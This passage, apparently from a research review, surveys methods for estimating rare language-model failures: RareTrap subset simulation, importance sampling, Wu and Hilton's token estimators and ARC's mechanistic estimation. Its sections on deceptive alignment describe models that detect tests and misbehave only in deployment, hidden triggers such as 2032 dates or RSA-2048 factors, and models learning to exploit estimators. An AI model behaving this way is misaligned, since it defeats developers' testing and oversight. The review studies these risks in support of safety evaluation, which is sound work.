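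RareTrap uses subset simulation, an engineering technique that breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. If A₁, A₂ and so on are increasingly severe events that lead up to the failure, then

P(failure) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(failure | last event before it).

One test estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, would generate at least 6,000 tokens:

1. The researchers sent 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the replies had at least 492 tokens.
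2. They made small random changes to the prompts behind those replies and kept a change only if the new reply also had at least 492 tokens. The rule for accepting changes preserves the original distribution of prompts within this group. Once they had 1,000 prompts again, the longest tenth of the replies had at least 1,022 tokens.
3. They repeated the process from there, and the threshold rose to 2,243 tokens.
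4. After another round, about 233 of the 1,000 replies had reached 6,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 2.3 in 10,000. It took 3,700 queries, because each round after the first reuses 100 prompts and needs 900 new queries. Plain sampling with the same number of queries would find an average of 0.86 failures.

If all the samples in each round were independent, the relative error would be about 17%, and plain sampling would need roughly 140,000 queries to match it. The method actually saves fewer queries than this suggests because each changed prompt resembles the one before it.

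#### What RareTrap measured

Eshra and colleagues studied two faults that waste computing resources: replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies that are almost entirely repetition. They tested ten open models for both faults and two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, only for length. When prompts were drawn from the same distribution, the share that caused overlong replies ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, and was 1.3% for GPT-5.4.

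The Claude result above is the lowest rate in the paper. Many of the other rates were high enough to measure without subset simulation. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts caused the fault, so the researchers just counted those prompts. The paper's claim that RareTrap can work with as few as 200 queries applies only to these cases.

To check the method, Eshra and colleagues ran it five times in each of four set-ups and compared the results with plain sampling. The average estimate fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling in all four set-ups. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons covered.

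Eshra and colleagues treat the rates as a way to compare models on the same prompts, because the rates don't describe ordinary use. RareTrap uses a small language model to turn random numbers into 40-token prompts that are not meant to resemble real requests. With one small model, 55% of the prompts caused overlong replies from Nemotron Nano 9B, but with another only 0.9% did. The provider's safety filter also blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude.

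The results for the commercial models are also uncertain because those models sampled their replies at random. A prompt that once produced an overlong reply might produce a short one next time, so one unusually long reply could steer the search toward prompts that aren't especially risky.

Subset simulation also needs a scale of severity, with near misses that lead toward the failure. Length provides one, but the search can still stall. In a test of Qwen3-14B with prompts built from fewer random numbers, the threshold sometimes failed to rise from one round to the next. An agent that deletes a company's backups may show no intermediate behaviour. If it deletes them only when the prompt contains a particular code word, prompts slightly closer to the code word won't cause slightly worse behaviour, and the search will probably miss the failure.

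### Who could run these tests

Both the steering method and iterative unalignment require the target's weights, and iterative unalignment also requires enough access to train a copy. Anyone can use these methods on an open-weight model. On a closed model, only the developer or an evaluator with internal access could use them, and they would have to guard the proposal as carefully as RePULSe's second model.

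Importance sampling itself needs less access. An outside evaluator could sample from a separate proposal and ask the developer only for the target's probability of each sampled text. The developer could provide these probabilities through an online service without releasing the model's weights. The difficulty would be finding a proposal similar enough to the target to keep the importance weights even. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* leaves it to future research to develop methods that work with such limited access.

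RareTrap is the only one of the three that an ordinary customer could run, but queries to commercial models are expensive, so Eshra and colleagues limited each test to four rounds. A customer also tests the complete service, including any filter. A developer using importance sampling on a filtered model would have to count an output as a failure only if it is harmful and gets past the filter. A proposal that produces openly harmful replies would then be a poor choice, because the filter would reject most of them. The proposal would need to produce subtler failures that the filter misses, and examples of those are the hardest to find.

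## Can failures be ruled out on inputs nobody has tested?

No current method can rule out failures of a large language model on inputs unlike those its developers have tested. A model might pass every test and fail only in a situation that nobody can reproduce yet, such as a particular year in the future. The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the risk of such failures from a model's internal workings, without finding an input that causes one. Its methods have outperformed plain sampling on very small language models and on simple networks with random weights, but they are far from working on a model of useful size.

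### How far a failure rate can rise

Suppose developers measure a failure rate F on prompts from a distribution D, and users then send prompts from a different distribution D′. If no prompt is more than M times as common under D′ as under D, the new failure rate F′ has a limit:

F′ ≤ M × F.

Each prompt adds its share of the traffic times its elicitation probability to the failure rate. No share has grown more than M-fold, so the failure rate can't have either. With F at one in a billion and M at 1,000, the developers can expect at most one failure per million prompts. But M can be enormous. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of prompt, which makes up one in 10 billion test prompts. If that kind becomes one in 100 prompts after release, the failure rate rises 100-million-fold. If users send a prompt that the test distribution leaves out entirely, M is infinite and F no longer limits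 the failure rate.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest using a test distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input a model might meet in deployment. This makes M, the largest ratio of an input's probability in deployment to its probability in testing, finite but very large, so F, the failure probability in testing, has to be tiny. If M is a trillion, guaranteeing that F′, the failure probability in deployment, stays below one in a million requires an F below 10⁻¹⁸. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 3 billion billion tests without a failure. Developers would therefore need a way to estimate probabilities far too small to measure by sampling.

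Such a wide distribution would also contain many bizarre inputs, on which a harmless model might do something foolish. Wu and Hilton add that a catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that no model could produce one by accident.

### Behaving well until 2032

In *Low probability estimation*, an October 2025 talk, Hilton imagines a model that infers the current year from its input, for instance from the dates on newspaper articles. The model does exactly what its developers want until its input indicates that the year is 2032, and then it does something completely different. This is a case of deceptive alignment, in which a model checks its input for signs of whether it is in training or deployment and behaves well only in training.

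Developers could run any number of tests with today's newspapers and find no failures. They could change the dates, but an article dated 2032 might name an implausible president or contain some other inconsistency. A capable model might notice the inconsistency and conclude that it was in a test. The measured failure rate would be zero until 2032, when it could rise to nearly 1.

Models can already tell many tests from real use, as GPT-5.2 did in OpenAI's 2026 study of simulated deployment. This doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 behaves worse when it takes a conversation to be real. But suppose another model recognised tests equally well, never failed when it suspected one, and otherwise failed once in 1,000 conversations:

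| Source of the prompts | Share the model takes to be real | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional tests | At most 1.1% | At most 1 in 91,000 |
| Simulated deployment | 94.9% | About 1 in 1,050 |
| Real deployment | 94.6% | About 1 in 1,060 |

The traditional tests would make the model look at least 86 times safer than it is. Replaying real conversations removes most of this error, but it can't cover conversations that haven't happened yet.

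A misaligned model could also misbehave at random, without a trigger, and too rarely to show up in tests. There would then be no special input to find.

### Describing a situation nobody can construct

Ordinary adversarial training needs an actual input on which the model fails, but relaxed adversarial training needs only a description of one. For example, an adversary might propose "a conversation that takes place in 2032". The developers would then estimate how likely the model is to fail in such a conversation and penalise it accordingly, even though they can't produce a convincing one.

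Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out a version of this as a contest over a distribution D of inputs. The adversary adjusts D to raise the probability of a catastrophe, while training adjusts the model to lower it. Both sides need an estimate of

E[c(x, y)], with x drawn from D and y the model's output.

Hilton explains how this might work for the 2032 model. The developers don't know who will be president, so they generate articles with random names and randomise the other details they are unsure of. An article somewhere in this distribution may look convincing. Three of the model's neurons might each detect one detail, and the bad behaviour might occur only if all three are active.

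Suppose each neuron is active for one article in 1,000, independently of the others, so that all three are active for one article in a billion. In a test of 100,000 articles, each neuron would be active about 100 times, but the test would have only a 0.01% chance of including an article that activates all three. An algorithm that accounted for how the neurons combine could still estimate the probability at one in a billion, and training could then weaken the connection. Without that training, every genuine article in 2032 would activate all three neurons.

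#### What stands in the way

David Matolcsi, who spent a year at the center, doubts that the full plan will work. In *Low Probability Estimation* (Matolcsi, 2025), he argues that the adversary's job is very hard because it has to describe a complex distribution in which every example is realistic, and guess that the model might misbehave there without being able to give an example of it doing so.

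The estimate also has to stay accurate when a model is trained to lower it. Such training may teach the model to exploit the estimator's errors, just as models can learn to exploit a reward model's errors in reinforcement learning. The model could also exploit errors in the test c.

Some triggers may be extremely rare under any input distribution that developers can write down. Matolcsi gives an old example from Christiano in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The model can check proposed factors by multiplying them, but the developers can't find the correct ones. If they put random primes of the right size into prompts, the chance of hitting a correct factor would be less than one in 10³⁰⁰. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of failure would then be too small to affect training.

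Hilton suggests that developers might define a distribution by a property its members share, even if they can't generate a single member. One example is "prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048". No existing method can handle such a distribution, but he suggests that a future estimator might.

Latent adversarial training, already in use, is another way to avoid searching for inputs. Researchers search instead for changes to a model's internal activity that cause bad outputs, then train the model to behave well despite them. Wu and Hilton note that this can work even when a bad input is hard to find. However, real inputs may never produce the internal states used in training, and a hidden trigger may produce a state that the search missed.

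Matolcsi is more hopeful about relaxed adversarial training using much simpler tools than those the center has in mind. The estimates wouldn't have to be accurate probabilities as long as lowering them made the model safer.

### Estimating the probability of a rare token

Wu and Hilton tested several estimators on a problem simple enough to have a known answer. They used transformers, the standard design for language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model always output its most likely next token, so the only randomness was in the prompt. The rare event was the model outputting one particular token, such as "tree".

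They built eight kinds of random prompt, each 21 to 34 tokens long. One consisted of hexadecimal characters, another of English words, and another of "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. Apart from fixed text such as "He screamed:", they drew each token independently, so the English prompts were strings of unrelated words. They developed the methods on four kinds and kept the other four for a final test, which gave similar results.

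To measure the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind. They chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could use only the equivalent of 65,536 runs of the model, in which even the most common target would appear 0.7 times on average. The measured probabilities of the rarest targets are uncertain because those tokens appeared only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

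#### Two ways of searching for inputs

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which makes the event more common in the sample and then reweights the results to correct for this. Both change the distribution of prompts rather than the distribution of replies.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probability of each token separately. If p_i(x) is the original probability of token x at position i, the new one is

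q_i(x) ∝ p_i(x) exp(s_i(x)/T).

The score s_i(x) estimates how much that token raises the target's logit, on average, and T controls how strongly the score changes the token's probability. With T = 1, a token that raises the logit by 2 becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to one that has no effect. The scores come from gradients, which measure how the logit responds to small changes in the input. Because the scores depend on the rest of the prompt, the method repeatedly draws new prompts and updates the scores.

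ITGIS can't represent combinations. If the target is likely only when the last two tokens match, no change to the separate probabilities will reliably produce a match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore scores the whole prompt:

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(M_t(x)/T),

where M_t(x) is the target's logit for prompt x. The method can't draw from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through possible prompts. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit prompts in proportion to q. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an automated search for jailbreaks.

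#### Two ways of extrapolating from internal activity

The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to find a prompt that causes the event. They run the model on ordinary random prompts, fit a probability distribution to its internal activity or logits, and calculate how often the event would occur under that distribution.

Gaussian Logit Difference, the simpler of the two, measures the target's logit minus the highest logit. If this difference averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2, it has to be five standard deviations above its average for the target to have the highest logit. Under a normal distribution, that happens about 3 times in 10 million. Wu and Hilton used a slightly adjusted formula, but the method still depends on rare cases following the pattern of common ones.

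Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes a weaker assumption. It splits the list of numbers that the model computes just before its logits into two parts, a and b. Part a lies along one chosen direction, and b contains everything else. The split makes a and b uncorrelated in the sample, and QLD assumes they are also fully independent. It then combines the a from every prompt with the b from every other prompt. With 65,536 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share in which the target token has the highest logit. Sorting the values of a avoids checking every pair.

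Suppose the target wins only when a and b both take unusual values, each of which occurs once in 10,000 prompts. The sample would contain about 6.6 prompts with each unusual value but almost certainly none with both. The artificial combinations would include about 43 with both, which gives the correct probability of one in 100 million if a and b are independent. Even if a and b are uncorrelated, their extreme values can still depend on each other, and the estimate may then be far off.

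#### How the methods scored

An ordinary squared error would hardly distinguish an estimate of one in a million from one in a billion. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

loss = p/q − log(p/q) − 1.

| Estimate | Loss |
|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 3.6 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 |
| Correct | 0 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 |
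| 100 times too low | 94 |

This loss suits safety work because it penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula, ax^c + b. For each target, they fitted the formula on the other 255 and tested it on the one left out. The adjustment makes the comparison possible, but it uses true probabilities that a developer worried about a real catastrophe wouldn't have.

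Both importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, did better than QLD, which did better than Gaussian Logit Difference. Gaussian Logit Difference barely beat a baseline that stood in for plain sampling by giving every target the same best-fitting probability. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smaller models, but MHIS did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. The four methods ranked in the same order when Wu and Hilton scored them by squared error on a logarithmic scale.

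The sampling methods that performed best were not especially advanced. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that more sophisticated ones exist and might have done better still, but the researchers left them out because they were more interested in activation extrapolation.

### Training a model to lower the estimate

Developers could use any of these estimates for training as well as measurement. If an estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights, gradient descent can adjust the weights to reduce it.

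Minimising a model's estimated failure probability amounts to adversarial training when the estimate comes from importance sampling. The estimate is a weighted count of the failures the search has found, so training can use only those failures. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero and there is nothing to reduce. Other methods can estimate the probability without finding a failure. QLD, for example, can give a positive estimate even when none of the 65,536 prompts causes the event, and training could then make the dangerous combinations of a and b less common.

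Wu and Hilton illustrate the advantage with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces one particular string is practically impossible, so adversarial training would never find a failure triggered by that string. But we can easily estimate the failure's probability by treating the output as random, which gives about one in 2²⁵⁶. For a less extreme trigger, the estimated probability might be large enough to train against.

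### A negative result and the case for continuing

Matolcsi praises the experiments but reads them as a negative result for the center's approach, because QLD, the method inspired by the center's theory, did worse than importance sampling. He also thinks the final goal is unachievable. His example is estimating how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random words from a dictionary, to write at least 100 words and end with "I want to kill you". There are so many unlikely ways to reach that ending that he doesn't see how to add up their probabilities.

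His reading of the result is fair, but the experiment tested only cases that suit importance sampling. Gradients led the search towards prompts that produced the target token, and no model had a trigger designed to be hard to find. Activation extrapolation is meant for cases where the search fails, and the experiment included no such cases. The experiment therefore provides evidence against QLD as a general estimator but little evidence about hidden triggers.

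In his talk, Hilton accepted that methods based on searching for inputs were ahead. He argued for continuing to work on analysing a model's internals, which might reveal the branch that leads to the bad behaviour, because a search can't be expected to find a cryptographic trigger or convince a suspicious model that the year is 2032. When a listener objected that real threats would involve long interactions, Hilton agreed that a useful method would have to handle many steps of generation, and perhaps programs the model runs along the way, which he called "scarily ambitious".

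### The matching sampling principle

The center has since organised its work around a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. It holds that if random sampling can estimate some property of a network, an algorithm that reasons from the network's structure can do at least as well in a similar amount of time. In the basic version, the algorithm gets about as much computation as n runs of the network, and its error has to satisfy

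(estimate − true value)² ≤ variance of the output / n.

The center calls such an algorithm "mechanistic" but has no formal definition of the term. Roughly, the algorithm must never extrapolate from behaviour it has examined to behaviour it hasn't just by assuming the two are similar. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs and outputs 1 on all 100 that are tested. Sampling would estimate the average output as 1. A mechanistic algorithm with a default guess of 0 would use only the 100 known cases and estimate 0.0001, unless there was a reason to expect the same output elsewhere. This caution is appropriate for a model that behaves well only in tests.

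An algorithm that only matched sampling would be no use for rare failures. For a failure rate of one in a million and 10,000 runs, the formula permits an error of one in 100,000, which is ten times the failure rate, so a guess of zero would pass. The center hopes that an algorithm able to match sampling on every network would far outperform it on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit. For example, if a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, estimating those probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

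The algorithm may need help finding that structure. Hilton pointed out that there may be no efficient way to tell whether a finished network contains a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted. The principle therefore allows the algorithm to receive an explanation, which could be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people. The Alignment Research Center hopes to build this explanation while it trains the network, using an amount of compute comparable to the training itself. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from 2026, says that the center doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of this step.

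### What worked in 2026

The center's clearest success so far is on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a grid of weights and applying a fixed function to each number. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs, without running any inputs through the networks.

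The method tracks cumulants, which are statistics that include averages, covariances, and measures of how far a distribution departs from the normal one. It starts with the known cumulants of the input and calculates how each layer changes them, up to the output. Tracking more cumulants generally improves the estimate in wide networks but takes more computation.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a wide enough network, the method reaches a small enough target error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers only certain activation functions, but the method also did well in experiments with more common ones. At a width of 256 and with the same amount of computation, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less in networks with four.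 With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

The method was particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. In networks with four hidden layers, it estimated how often a value would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For probabilities of around 2 in a million, the typical error was under 30%, whereas that many samples would usually have included no such event. The method continued to beat the alternatives for probabilities down to about 2 in 100 million.

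These networks are very far from a large language model. One with four hidden layers has about 330,000 weights, roughly 20,000 times fewer than the 6.9-billion-parameter models in the pretraining experiments. Depth is also a problem, since Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each more complicated than an MLP layer. The biggest difference is that these networks are untrained. Their random weights contain no learned behaviour or hidden trigger, so success on them tests the mathematics but doesn't show that the method can find a deceptive model.

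Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't extend to trained networks. They did use the method to train a tiny network to imitate another, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The center and the contest platform AIcrowd have since launched a competition to improve the estimates, with a prize pool of at least $100,000 for the later rounds. The competition also uses random networks. AIcrowd says that developing methods for trained networks is the ultimate goal and is "remarkably hard".

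### The choice of inputs is also an assumption

All of these estimates require someone to specify the distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton used strings of independent tokens, and the 2026 experiments used random numbers. But real users write connected sentences, send follow-up questions and copy one another's prompts.

Matolcsi gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically only if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. Assuming the properties are independent gives an estimate that all three occur together in about 8 prompts per trillion. But unkind prompts may also tend to be untrue. If one prompt in a million has all three properties, the estimate is 125,000 times too low, and the sample had only a 1% chance of containing such a prompt. The correlation depends on what users write,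 so even a perfect analysis of the model might not reveal it.

According to Matolcsi, the center usually replies that its estimates need only be as good as what the model "knows" about such correlations. For example, a model that waits for a trigger may have some expectation of how often the trigger will occur. Matolcsi finds this position reasonable for some purposes, but says that after a year of trying he still couldn't explain what the standard means. The standard would also do little to predict accidental failures, because a model has no reason to have learned how often users will happen to set them off.

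In its 2026 account, the center proposes to learn the input distribution from samples while analysing the model mechanistically. Samples are needed because nobody can deduce from a network's weights how often people ask for help with homework. The center argues that this is safe because training may have shaped the model to fool its developers, while nothing has shaped the outside world to do so. That is plausible for homework questions but not for attackers, who choose their prompts to cause failures. The center has spent very little time on real input distributions so far. Even an exact estimate would hold only for the distribution that the developers specified, and they would still have to judge whether it covered what users will send in the future.
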